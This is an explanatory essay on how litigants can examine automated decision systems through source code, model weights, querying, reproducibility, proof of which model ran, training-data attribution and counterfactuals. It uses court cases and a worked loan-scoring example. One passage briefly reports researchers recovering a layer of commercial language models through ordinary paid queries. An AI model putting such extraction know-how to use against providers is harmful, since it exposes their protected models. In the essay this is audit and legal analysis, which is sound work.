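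The judges also used Perlin's own estimate as a reason to reject his company's terms for reviewing the code. The company had offered to let a defence expert read it under supervision and take handwritten notes, but nobody could review 170,000 lines that way. The order covered bug reports, change logs and design documents as well as the code, and the judges accepted that the expert needed to run the program.

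The court was less careful with history. Early in its opinion, it wrote that analysts found errors in STRmix after a court forced disclosure of its code, but it later conceded that testing had found them first. Within two weeks of the opinion, STRmix (2021) complained that some of the briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider on the same day, saying it had relied on incorrect information.

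Even with that correction, the makers' argument has limits. A validation study covers only the version tested, and one group that filed a brief in *Pickett* pointed out that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the prosecution cited. The New York laboratory had also changed its program after validation. The argument works best when results can be compared with a right answer. Testers can make DNA mixtures from known people and check that the ratio supports the correct conclusion about who contributed, but they cannot check whether it should have been a thousand or a million. Validation figures, like a lender's default rate, also cannot settle a dispute about how the program reached a result.

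### Spain's BOSCO ruling

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. According to FSFE (2026), a European free-software group, Spain created the discount in 2009 for an estimated 5 million households. After a court ruling led to stricter rules, all recipients had to register again by the end of 2018, and BOSCO rechecked their eligibility. Configuration errors in the program affected thousands of vulnerable people.

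Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. In 2019 Spain's transparency council granted everything except the code, and two courts upheld that refusal. They held that copyright protects the state's software as it does anyone else's. They also accepted a government technology official's evidence that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach connected databases, which hold tax records and show who is disabled or has suffered domestic violence. The second court added that the program was only a tool, because people could still challenge the decision it produced.

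Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called the copyright argument an excuse. In September 2025, the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's highest court, ruled in Civio's favour in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). It held that exceptions to public access require weighing the interests involved, and that in this case the government should provide the code. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities. Unlike a litigant seeking discovery, Civio did not need to be suing over a refused discount.

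Disclosing the source code is unusually informative here because BOSCO applies written rules. A decree and a ministerial order define who counts as a vulnerable consumer, so a reader can compare the code with the legal criteria and look for missing or altered conditions. At the hearing, Civio said it would accept just the lines that make the decision, so that it could make this comparison. The specification it already had was not a substitute, because it describes only what the ministry wanted the program to do. The second court's point about challenging decisions is weaker than it looks, because someone wrongly refused a discount may assume that the program applied the law correctly and never complain.

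### Where the rule goes in a learned model

The lender in the loan example has no decree to compare with its code. If a programmer had written the postcode rule by hand, the program would contain something like this:

```
if short_history and postcode_group:
    score = score + 30
```

A lawyer with no training could find that line and ask who wrote it. The program that actually scored the applicant looks more like this:

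```
for each term:
    score = score + weight[term] * value[term]
if score >= 50:
    refuse
```

The terms are the three inputs and every combination of them, seven in all, and the weights are in a separate file. The file contains 20 for low income, 10 for short history, 30 for short history combined with the postcode group, and 0 for the other four. No line of the program treats the postcode differently from income. If someone changed the 30 to 0, the refused applicant would score 30 and get the loan, with no change to the program.

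In *Show Us the Data*, Grant and Wischik (2020) argue that reading source code cannot explain machine learning, because a model's behaviour comes from patterns in data. They think much of the legal writing on explanation wrongly assumes a program that works by logical steps. They expect litigants to demand the training data instead of the source code.

They are right about the postcode rule, but people still write the code around a learned model, and that code can be worth reading:

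| Part of the code | What it could reveal in the loan example |
|---|---|
| Training objective | Whether the fitting procedure predicted missed repayments or copied past loan officers, and how heavily it penalised each kind of mistake |
| Preprocessing | Whether the program records a missing credit file as a short history, which would cost a newcomer 10 points, or 40 in the postcode group |
| Excluded inputs | That the program reads the postcode and never reads ethnicity |
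| Cut-off | That the lender refuses applicants who score 50 or more |
| Overrides | Any instruction to approve, refuse or refer certain applicants regardless of their score |

Preprocessing probably deserves the most attention, because programmers often write it quickly to work around a problem with the data. The function that dropped DNA evidence in New York was such a fix. A tester who only runs the model could also easily overlook a missing file recorded as a short history, because entering three 1s skips the preprocessing where that error occurs.

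A list of excluded inputs can rebut an accusation that the model uses ethnicity, but it doesn't show whether other inputs act as proxies for it. Cut-offs and overrides may be stored outside the code, in a settings file or database, so an applicant should also ask for the settings, change logs and version history, much as Pickett did. The request must also be relevant to the claim. In the nH Predict case, the judge refused a request for the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to a broken promise.

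### Is disclosure necessary at all?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that disclosing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated process is fair. It is insufficient partly because code is hard to understand, even for experts. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine from a program's text everything the program will do. A learned model's code may also show only how the model was trained, not the rule that training produced. And a reader cannot tell from the code alone whether the organisation used it to make the disputed decision.

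Their argument that disclosing source code is unnecessary relies on cryptography. Before making any decisions, an organisation could publish a commitment to its program and weights, the digital equivalent of putting them in a sealed envelope. It could not then change either without being detected. If someone challenged a decision, the organisation would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lender, for example, could prove that the committed model gives an applicant a score of 60 without revealing any of the weights. The applicant would then know that the lender had not made up a rule just for them.

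This would solve a problem that ordinary disclosure does not. But a lender that penalised everyone in the postcode group in the same way would pass the test, and so would a laboratory that dropped DNA data by the same secret rule in every case. Kroll and his co-authors reply that designers can also build systems to prove further properties, such as that a program ignores a certain input. Even if the lender proved that it ignores ethnicity, that would not help the applicant learn about the 30 points.

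The best reply to Kroll and his co-authors is that a proof covers only the questions somebody has thought to ask. The defence experts who examined the New York code did not know beforehand that it contained a 97% threshold. Disclosure lets an opponent find such things, and it works even on systems whose makers did not plan for proofs, which are the systems most claimants face. Courts rarely expect one piece of evidence to prove a whole case, so the fact that code is insufficient is no reason to withhold it. For a learned model, the same reasoning favours asking for the weights as well, because someone who read only the lender's code would never find the 30.

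## What do the weights show, and what does running the model add?

The weights file in the loan example holds seven numbers, four of them zero, and anyone who opens it will find the 30. An expert can read weights like these or use them to run the model again. As models grow, it becomes hopeless to read the weights, though an expert can still run the model fairly easily.

A regression is about as easy to read as the loan model, because it multiplies each input by a number called a coefficient and adds up the results, but interpreting the coefficients takes some care. A coefficient of 0.1 on annual income in dollars can matter far more than a coefficient of 20 on a yes-or-no question. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, the fitting procedure may also split the weight between their coefficients almost arbitrarily.

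A large language model has billions of weights, and no single one stands for income or postcode. Reading all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at one a second would take more than 2,000 years, and the reader would learn almost nothing. Researchers are trying to interpret groups of internal components instead. An expert with a copy of the weights can also run the model to repeat a decision in seconds, then change one fact and run it again to see whether the decision changes.

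### Eight applicants, then a quadrillion

With only three yes-or-no inputs, an expert can run the loan model on every possible file:

| Low income | Short history | Postcode group | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | Loan |
| No | No | Yes | 0 | Loan |
| No | Yes | No | 10 | Loan |
| No | Yes | Yes | 40 | Loan |
| Yes | No | No | 20 | Loan |
| Yes | No | Yes | 20 | Loan |
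| Yes | Yes | No | 30 | Loan |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 60 | Refused |

This table is a complete account of the model's behaviour. Producing it doesn't require seeing the weights, and it even reveals them. The third and fourth rows differ only in the postcode, and their scores differ by 30, while the first two rows show that the postcode has no effect on the score of someone with a long history.

An expert who saw only the decisions, without the score column, would see that the lender refuses only people with all three features, so the features would look interchangeable. The expert could not tell that the postcode works through the short history, or predict whom the lender would refuse if it lowered the cut-off to 30.

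A model with 50 yes-or-no inputs has about 10<sup>15</sup> possible files. Testing a million a second would take about 36 years, so the expert has to sample. A random sample is good evidence of how often something happens. If the expert tests 10,000 random files and changing the postcode never changes the decision, it very probably does so in fewer than 3 in 10,000 of all possible files. But a penalty that requires 20 particular answers would apply to only about one random file in a million, and a sample of 10,000 would miss it about 99 times out of 100. The expert should also test files from people who actually applied, because their answers are not random combinations.

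Testing one refused applicant's case takes far fewer runs. Changing each of 50 inputs in turn takes 50 runs, and changing every possible pair takes another 1,225. The pairs are worth testing because, with the cut-off at 30, neither income nor postcode showed an effect until both were changed. An expert can therefore test a single decision quite thoroughly, even when any claim about how the model treats everyone has to rest on a sample.

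### *Flores v. Stanford*

One American court has ordered a company to hand over a model simple enough to read. In 2018, people serving sentences of up to life in New York for crimes they committed as children sued the state's parole board, arguing that it was denying them a real chance of release based on maturity and rehabilitation. Part of their case concerned COMPAS, the risk tool from *Loomis*. The board must consider COMPAS scores and explain any departure from them, and the claimants alleged that the tool sometimes counts youth against a person.

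According to the September 2021 *Opinion & Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, had already disclosed that age was an input, but not how much weight it carried. In February 2021, Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy had ordered the company to produce the regression models for two scales, one predicting reoffending in general and the other violent reoffending. She also ordered it to produce its "norm group" data, the records of offenders from several jurisdictions that it used to build the models and to convert raw scores into the results the board sees. The models were needed because they could show how age affects a score, and the data because they could show whether the statistics were suitable for people convicted as children.

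Under the protective order, only eight named lawyers could examine the material, and the claimants' lawyers could not understand it. They wanted help from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a prominent critic of COMPAS. She had tried to work out the formula from outside and had said that Northpointe should be put out of business. The company argued that giving her access would threaten its "very existence".

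Judge McCarthy found Rudin's comments troubling but let her see the material. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had agreed under oath to obey the protective orders. McCarthy reasoned that believing a formula should be public does not make someone likely to leak it. She also accepted that the lawyers' own access was useless without an expert.

Under the conditions, Rudin would get the material only on paper, could not "copy, scan or otherwise duplicate or manipulate" it or use it in her other work, and would have to destroy her notes when the case ended. Paper may be enough for a regression, because an expert can calculate a score by hand from printed coefficients, but it is a poor way to study a large set of records. Read literally, the ban on manipulation would have stopped Rudin from typing the data into a computer to refit the models or compare age groups. Similar terms would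 make access to a language model's weights useless. In *Pickett*, by contrast, the judges accepted that the defence expert needed to run the program.

Northpointe also objected that all but one of the named claimants had favourable scores when the board refused them. McCarthy replied that the weight COMPAS gives to youth was relevant to the constitutional claims whatever each person's score. That seems right for discovery, where relevance is a broad test, but the favourable scores would have made causation hard to prove at trial. According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022), a parole panel praised Lawrence Bartley's "overall low COMPAS score" in 2017 and refused him anyway. A formula more favourable to young people would probably not have helped him.

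In that complaint, filed eight months after McCarthy's ruling on Rudin, the claimants still alleged only "on information and belief" that COMPAS sometimes treats youth as an aggravating factor. Rudin may have found something, but the protective order prohibited them from publicly filing what was in the material. In February 2023, the trial judge declined for the time being to let the case proceed as a class action and told the parties to discuss a settlement. They were in mediation that May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, which lists the case as ongoing and records no ruling on how COMPAS treats age.

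The dispute may end without one. WRVO's *NY state proposes new rule that could make parole easier* (2025) reports that the state proposed requiring the board to give "great weight" to the characteristics of youth, partly to help settle the suit. New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) supported the proposal, but asked the board to make clear that the rule must not count against people who are still young when they come up for parole. The claimants had made much the same complaint about COMPAS.

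### Levels of access

AI auditors have had a similar argument about how much they need to see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and co-authors argued that auditors who can only submit inputs and look at outputs will miss too much. With the weights, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study a model's internals and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and co-authors also wanted auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. In the loan example, each level of access to the model would reveal something different:

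| Access | What the applicant's expert could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | The lender refuses only people with all three features. | How much each feature counts |
| Scores as well | The postcode adds 30 points if the history is short. | Why the fitting procedure chose 30 |
| Full weights | The same, without having to test every file | Why the fitting procedure chose 30 |
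| Weights and fine-tuning | Whether a model refitted without the postcode predicts default as well | Why the fitting procedure chose 30 |

For a model this small, the full weights add almost nothing to the scores. They are more useful for a large model, where they let an expert run as many tests as the computing budget allows without the company seeing each one. Fine-tuning could help a claimant propose a less discriminatory alternative in a disparate impact case. But a retrained model is a different model, so its answers are not direct evidence of why the original refused anyone.

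Companies have good commercial reasons to resist even the second level. Eight scores are enough to work out the whole loan formula, and outputs can also reveal parts of much larger models. In 2024, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered one layer of two OpenAI language models through ordinary paid queries, using the output probabilities the service supplied. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. A court order to supply scores instead of weights may therefore protect a company's secrets less than people assume.

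Another weakness of queries is that the company controls what answers them. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the weights Meta had published. The pattern of outputs differed at 11 of the services. They may have had innocent reasons, such as compressing a model to save money, but an expert testing one of these services would not be testing the model Meta published.

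Regulators now have clearer powers to inspect models than litigants do. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model through queries or other technical means, including source code, to evaluate it. A refused loan applicant still has to persuade a judge to order access. For a dispute about one decision, unlimited queries that return scores would probably be enough, provided they are run on a preserved copy of the model and supervised by someone other than the lender. The case for handing over the weights is stronger if the claimant has reason to suspect a rarely triggered rule or a substituted model.

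### Running the same model twice

The loan formula always gives the same file the same score. Now suppose that the lender replaces it with a language model that reads the application and answers "approve" or "refuse". To reproduce a refusal, an expert would need:

- the exact version of the weights, since a provider may update a model without changing its name
- the application as the model received it, after any preprocessing
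- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the lender puts before every application
- the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word
- the random seed, the starting number from which the computer generates those chance choices
- whatever the model's tools returned, such as a credit report as it stood that day

Even then, rerunning the model may not reproduce its original output. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one, so repeated runs should give identical text, "at least theoretically", according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring models' cultural values, reports that Anthropic's documentation warns customers that outputs may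 still vary.

*GYROval* also cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open-weight model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. A server changes that order depending on how many requests it is processing together. When the company used software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched.

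A one-word decision may vary less than the long answer that came out in eighty versions, because a long text gives the model many more chances to diverge. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, the variation left at temperature zero is limited to the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of chip and with different numbers of requests processed together. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly.

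Even short answers can change when a model is run again on the same input. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) measured how consistently models assigned the same label to the same input. At temperature zero, Mistral Large's consistency rate was 97.3% in one study and 91.1% in another. At temperature 1.5, the rates fell to 82.8% and 61.1%.

When a model is almost evenly split between approving and refusing an application, a small unfair factor could have tipped the decision, but a single rerun proves little for either side because the result can change from run to run. The expert should run the original file and the altered file many times each and compare how often the model refuses. Suppose it refuses the original 60 times in 100 and the same file with a different postcode 40 times in 100. The postcode clearly matters, but the applicant may still struggle to prove that it probably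 caused this particular refusal. In toxic exposure cases, American courts have often looked for a doubling of the risk before accepting statistics as proof of probable causation, and an increase from 40 to 60 falls short.

Setting the temperature to zero for the rerun would make the evidence look more consistent but could make it misleading. A model that refuses a file 60% of the time at the lender's normal setting would refuse it almost every time at zero, which would hide the role of chance in the decision. *GYROval* cites researcher Evan Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias a measurement. In Miller's worked example, lowering it from one to zero moved the expected result from two-thirds to three-quarters. An expert should use the lender's setting and can report results at zero as a separate test.

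### Proving which model ran

None of these tests helps if the lender hasn't kept the necessary records. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant generally has up to five years to sue. But Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for only 25 months, and it does not expressly mention the model. Parties in American lawsuits must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect litigation, but a lender may have replaced its model several times before anyone complains. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but CK and the *Flores* claimants spent years in court. That duty, along with others in the Act, has been postponed until December 2027.

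A lender that wants to be able to prove which model it used can start by recording a hash of the model's weights with each decision. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different one. An expert can later hash the file produced in discovery and check whether it matches the record. The lender should give a copy of the hash to someone independent at the time of the decision, since a company that controls both the file and the record could replace both. It should also hash the system prompt and settings, because a different prompt can change the decision even if the weights stay the same.

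A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not that this file produced the refusal. Logs can link the file to the refusal, but the lender writes them. Kroll and his co-authors proposed zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish that a committed model turns a particular input into a particular output. These proofs used to be impractical for large models, but in *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A lender with 30 days to answer an applicant could wait that long.

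Such a proof would not show the applicant why the lender refused. A proof that the file scores 60 would look the same if all 60 points came from low income. It would still be valid if the lender's preprocessing had wrongly recorded a missing credit file as a short history, unless the proof covered that step.

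## What does the training data explain?

An expert who has every weight in the loan model still needs the records of past borrowers to find out why the fitting procedure added 30 points for a short credit history in certain postcodes. A claimant might use those records to show where a pattern came from, or that the developer knew or should have known of a flaw in the data. A claimant might also want to trace one output to particular records, which is much harder with a large model.

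### The year the factory closed

Suppose a large factory in the postcode group closed during one of the years in the lender's records. Many local borrowers with short credit histories lost their jobs and defaulted. The applicant's expert deletes those defaults and refits the model the same way. The penalty for a short history in the postcode group falls from 30 points to 15, and the other weights stay the same. The applicant now scores 20 + 10 + 15 = 45 and gets the loan.

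This proves that the defaults from that year changed the outcome, given the rest of the lender's data, its code and its cut-off. It also shows where half of the penalty came from, but the other 15 points still need an explanation. Those people did default, so it doesn't show that the records are wrong, and the lender can argue that areas with one big employer are riskier. It also doesn't show that the applicant would have repaid, or that anyone meant to disadvantage a minority.

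The lender also has a good objection to the method. Deleting a year's defaults while keeping the same year's repayments will make almost any group look safer. A fairer test would delete everyone in the postcode group from that year, and it could easily give a different answer:

| Rows left out | Penalty | Applicant's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | Refused |
| Local defaults from the factory year | 15 | 45 | Loan |
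| All local borrowers from the factory year | 22 | 52 | Refused |

No single borrower's record determined the outcome either. If 300 people defaulted that year and the effects of their records add up, each record accounts for 0.05 points, and the expert would have to delete 201 of them to bring the score below 50.

In a disparate impact case, the claimant could also offer the refitted model as a less discriminatory alternative.

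### What the lender could have noticed

A chart of defaults by year and postcode would have shown the spike, so the applicant can argue that a careful lender would have found it. But the data alone cannot show whether anyone looked. The applicant needs emails, notes on how analysts cleaned the data, and any test results to show that. An analyst's note reading "factory closure, consider excluding" would be much stronger evidence that the lender knew about the spike than any statistical analysis of the records.

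Sometimes the question is whether the data suited the people the model would be used to assess. The *Flores* claimants wanted COMPAS's norm data to check this, and gaps in the data helped to discredit Idaho's Medicaid budget tool. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, one of the postponed duties, will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for likely biases, which will make it harder for them to excuse a failure to check.

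### Leaving out one row at a time

The factory example was easy because the expert already suspected a particular group of rows. Data attribution is a family of methods for finding influential training examples without such a suspicion. In the basic experiment, called leave-one-out retraining, the expert fits the model on all the data and records the output in question, then deletes one example, refits the model, and compares the two outputs. A lender with 100,000 past borrowers would have to refit its model 100,000 times to test every borrower this way, which is feasible for a three-input formula but not for a large neural network.

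Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Instead of deleting an example, they calculated what would happen if it counted very slightly more or less, and extrapolated from there. The estimated effect of deleting example *z* is:

change in *f* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- *f* is the number to explain. Koh and Liang mostly used the model's error on a test case, but nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a court would want the score.
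- *n* is the number of training examples.
- *L*(*z*) is the loss on example *z*, a measure of how badly the model predicts that example's outcome.
- ∇, the gradient, is a list showing how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table describing how the average loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into a change in the weights, allowing for the resistance of all the others.

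For example, suppose a model predicts the same default rate for everyone, the average among ten past borrowers, four of whom defaulted. Its only weight is 0.4. If the loss is half the squared error, *H* is 1 and the gradient for a borrower who defaulted is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The formula estimates that deleting that borrower changes the prediction by −0.06, to 0.34. Refitting the model without that borrower gives three defaults among nine, or about 0.33, which is close to the estimate.

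The estimate is much less accurate for a group. Adding the estimates for all four defaulters gives a prediction of 0.16, but the true answer is 0 because the remaining six borrowers all repaid. Koh and Liang left group effects as an open question. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposed a correction that improved the estimates for linear models. An expert in the factory case should refit the model instead of estimating the effect.

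Koh and Liang also tested the method on a model that predicted which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The original data included 24 children, three of whom were readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the 21 who were not, and the resulting model misjudged many other children. Looking at the weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. When the researchers calculated influence for one misjudged child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times more influential than any other patient.

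### Do the estimates match retraining?

An influence estimate predicts what retraining would do, so an opponent can test it by retraining. That should help under *Daubert*, but the estimates' accuracy depends heavily on the model. Koh and Liang's estimates for a network of 2,616 weights had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of actual retraining, where 1 would be perfect.

Basu, Pope and Feizi tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). On a standard set of handwritten digits, the correlation fell from 0.95 for a small network to 0.24 for ResNet-50, a deep one. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both images they tested. Accuracy also varied with the case being explained, and on the largest dataset even the retraining results were noisy. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the evidence and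 the procedures researchers use to validate these estimates in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

Newer methods do far better. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate each training example's influence exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. They tested the method by repeatedly deleting a random 1% of the training examples, retraining, and measuring how closely the predicted outputs matched the actual ones in rank order. MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image model, against about 0.25 for earlier methods, and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. On Gemma, the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

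Explaining one prediction this way costs roughly three to five times as much as training the model. That may be affordable for a single applicant but not for a class of thousands. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, looked for a cheaper way to explain 500 predictions at once. With 1% of the data removed, their best method for this purpose gave these correlations:

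| Backward runs for 500 predictions | Image model | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

A high score on this test is still not enough for a court. The researchers delete examples at random, whereas a litigant would delete examples that probably all shift the decision in the same direction. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and it works only if small changes to the data affect training smoothly, which sometimes requires changing the training procedure. It seems best to use data attribution to find suspicious rows, then retrain without them to confirm the effect.

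Retraining a neural network on the same data can produce a different model, because developers usually start from random weights and feed in the examples in random order, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three popular attribution methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changed. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by keeping the starting weights and the order fixed, so they can ask how "this specific model" would have turned out on different data. A refused applicant wants to know the same thing, but an expert can use this approach only if the lender recorded the starting weights and the order. If it didn't, the expert can retrain many times with and without the disputed rows and compare how often the applicant is refused. The problem doesn't arise with an ordinary regression,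 which normally has a single best fit.

### Tracing what a language model wrote

Researchers can now calculate influence estimates for very large language models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did so for a model with 70 billion weights and a set of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, using up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method. But retraining such a model hundreds of times to check the estimates is too expensive, so it is hard to know how accurate they are.

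Smaller experiments suggest caution about influence functions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the sentences that supported a given fact, to identify facts that a model had learned from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions would rank those sentences highly. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. With one method, on models trained on Wikipedia, 19% mentioned both halves and 66% mentioned only one. Many of these sentences were relevant in some way, since a model may learn about Paris from sentences that never mention France. But the researchers warn that relying on such rankings could lead to "unwarranted blame".

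In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. TRAK, a widely used attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when it appeared in 50. The share found by EK-FAC, a more elaborate method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. Two changes to the scoring raised success rates by 35 to 72 percentage points, so some of the failure is fixable. Still, if 50 documents teach the same thing, deleting one may change nothing, and naming that document as the cause would be misleading.

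Similarity search, which looks for training text resembling the output, is easier to explain to a jury. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a resemblance does not show that the model relied on that text. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) is more optimistic about attribution as forensic evidence in copyright cases, citing the example of an artist's hidden watermark turning up in a generated image. The watermark would be strong evidence that the developer used the artist's work, but this kind of evidence would do much less to explain why a model refused a loan. *DataDignity* (2026) describes its tool for finding source documents as an aid for human reviewers, not a way to assign legal responsibility.

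### A locked room in San Francisco

None of these methods is any use to a claimant who cannot get at the data. Copyright lawsuits against AI companies offer the most detailed recent examples of how litigants do so. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued the developer of the Claude models for using their books. In February 2025, the two sides agreed on inspection terms and submitted them to the judge as a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025):

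- The writers' lawyers and experts would examine the data at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco or another secure location, on a computer with no internet connection.
- Anthropic would supply Python, some standard data-analysis packages and other search tools on reasonable request.
- Visitors would sign a log and could not bring phones, cameras or storage devices. Anthropic could watch from outside the room to prevent copying.
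- Visitors could take notes but not copy data into them. If they asked for extracts for a court filing, Anthropic had five business days to supply them or object.

A lender could use a similar arrangement, but a loan applicant would need more from it. Writers can search for the titles of their books, and finding one in the data may prove a large part of a copying claim. The applicant's file is probably not in the training data, and the applicant may never have heard of the factory closure, so an expert would have to explore the records freely, refit the model with the lender's code, and take the results away. One of the packages on Anthropic's list could refit the small loan regression in seconds, but refitting a large network takes specialised hardware. The applicant's lawyers should settle these points before the inspection starts.

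The company may also object to the expert. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists suing several image-generator developers wanted to show confidential material to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. Zhao's team makes Glaze and Nightshade, programs that alter artwork so that models trained on it make mistakes. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the US District Court for the Northern District of California weighed the risk of harm to the companies against the artists' need for this particular expert, and sided with the companies (*Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao*, 2025).

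Zhao said both tools were essentially finished and that the training data would not help develop them. Cisneros accepted this, but Zhao had not agreed to stop making similar tools during the case. She found that he was in "functional competition" with the companies even though he was an academic, and thought he might unintentionally use what he learned. She also concluded that the artists could find another expert, noting that one of Zhao's former students was already serving as an expert in a similar case against Google.

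In *Flores*, by contrast, the judge admitted Cynthia Rudin despite her public attacks on COMPAS's developer. The two rulings are compatible if courts distinguish criticising a product from building tools that work against it. A lender could use the *Andersen* reasoning against an expert who designs software to help borrowers beat credit models, but would have a weaker case against one who only publishes audits of those models.

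### Records that nobody can produce

Even a cooperative lender may not have the data. Regulation B's 25-month retention period for applications is shorter than the history behind many credit models, and the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. If the lender has deleted the records from the factory year, their effect remains in the weights, but nobody can measure it by refitting the model without them. News reports and unemployment figures might make the explanation plausible, but they could not show that the penalty would have been 15.

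Other records never existed, such as repayment records for people a lender refused, so the lender's data may contain few borrowers like the applicant. Attribution methods can rank only the examples in the data. In Koh and Liang's hospital experiment, the method identified the four remaining children, but an investigator would still have had to work out that 20 others were missing.

The data may also belong to someone else. Workday successfully argued that it did not control its customers' applicant records. A lender that adapts another company's language model will usually hold only its own fine-tuning examples, so even a perfect analysis of them would leave out what the model learned before fine-tuning. The applicant may have to subpoena the company that built the original model, which will also have trade secrets to protect.

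Training records about past borrowers are also private, unlike published books. An expert can usually work without names or account numbers, but the factory analysis needs dates and postcodes. In a small town, those details may identify a former factory worker who defaulted. The lender could seek a protective order. It could also run the expert's code itself and hand over only the totals, but someone independent should then supervise the run.

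Ethnicity is harder because Regulation B generally forbids American lenders from asking about it, with exceptions such as mortgages. Experts often estimate it from surnames and addresses instead. In the loan example, they would be testing whether the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity using estimates partly based on addresses, which could make the link look stronger than it is.

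## Does a counterfactual show what made the difference?

A lender can tell a refused applicant something useful without showing them its data, code or weights. For example, it can say, "You would have got the loan if your income had been higher." This is a counterfactual, a statement that a different input would have produced a different decision. It is short and reveals little about the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But it is usually only one of several true counterfactuals that the lender could have given.

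### The nearest file that gets the loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations should explain automated decisions this way even where the GDPR does not require it. In their example, a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They look for the smallest change that gives the desired result. A program searches for an altered file *x′* that makes this total as small as possible:

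λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

- *x* is the applicant's real file.
- *f* is the model, with its weights held fixed.
- *y′* is the result the applicant wanted. The squared term is zero if the altered file gets that result.
- λ sets the penalty for missing that result. The program keeps raising λ until the altered file comes close enough.
- *d* is the distance between the two files.

Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD is the median gap between people's values and the middle value, so a £5,000 change counts for less where incomes vary widely. This measure tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

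The loan example doesn't need a search program, because all seven other possible files get the loan when the cut-off is 50. Three of them differ from the applicant's file in only one input: an adequate income (a score of 40), a long credit history (20) or a different postcode (30). The lender can therefore truthfully say that an adequate income would have changed the decision, and never mention the postcode.

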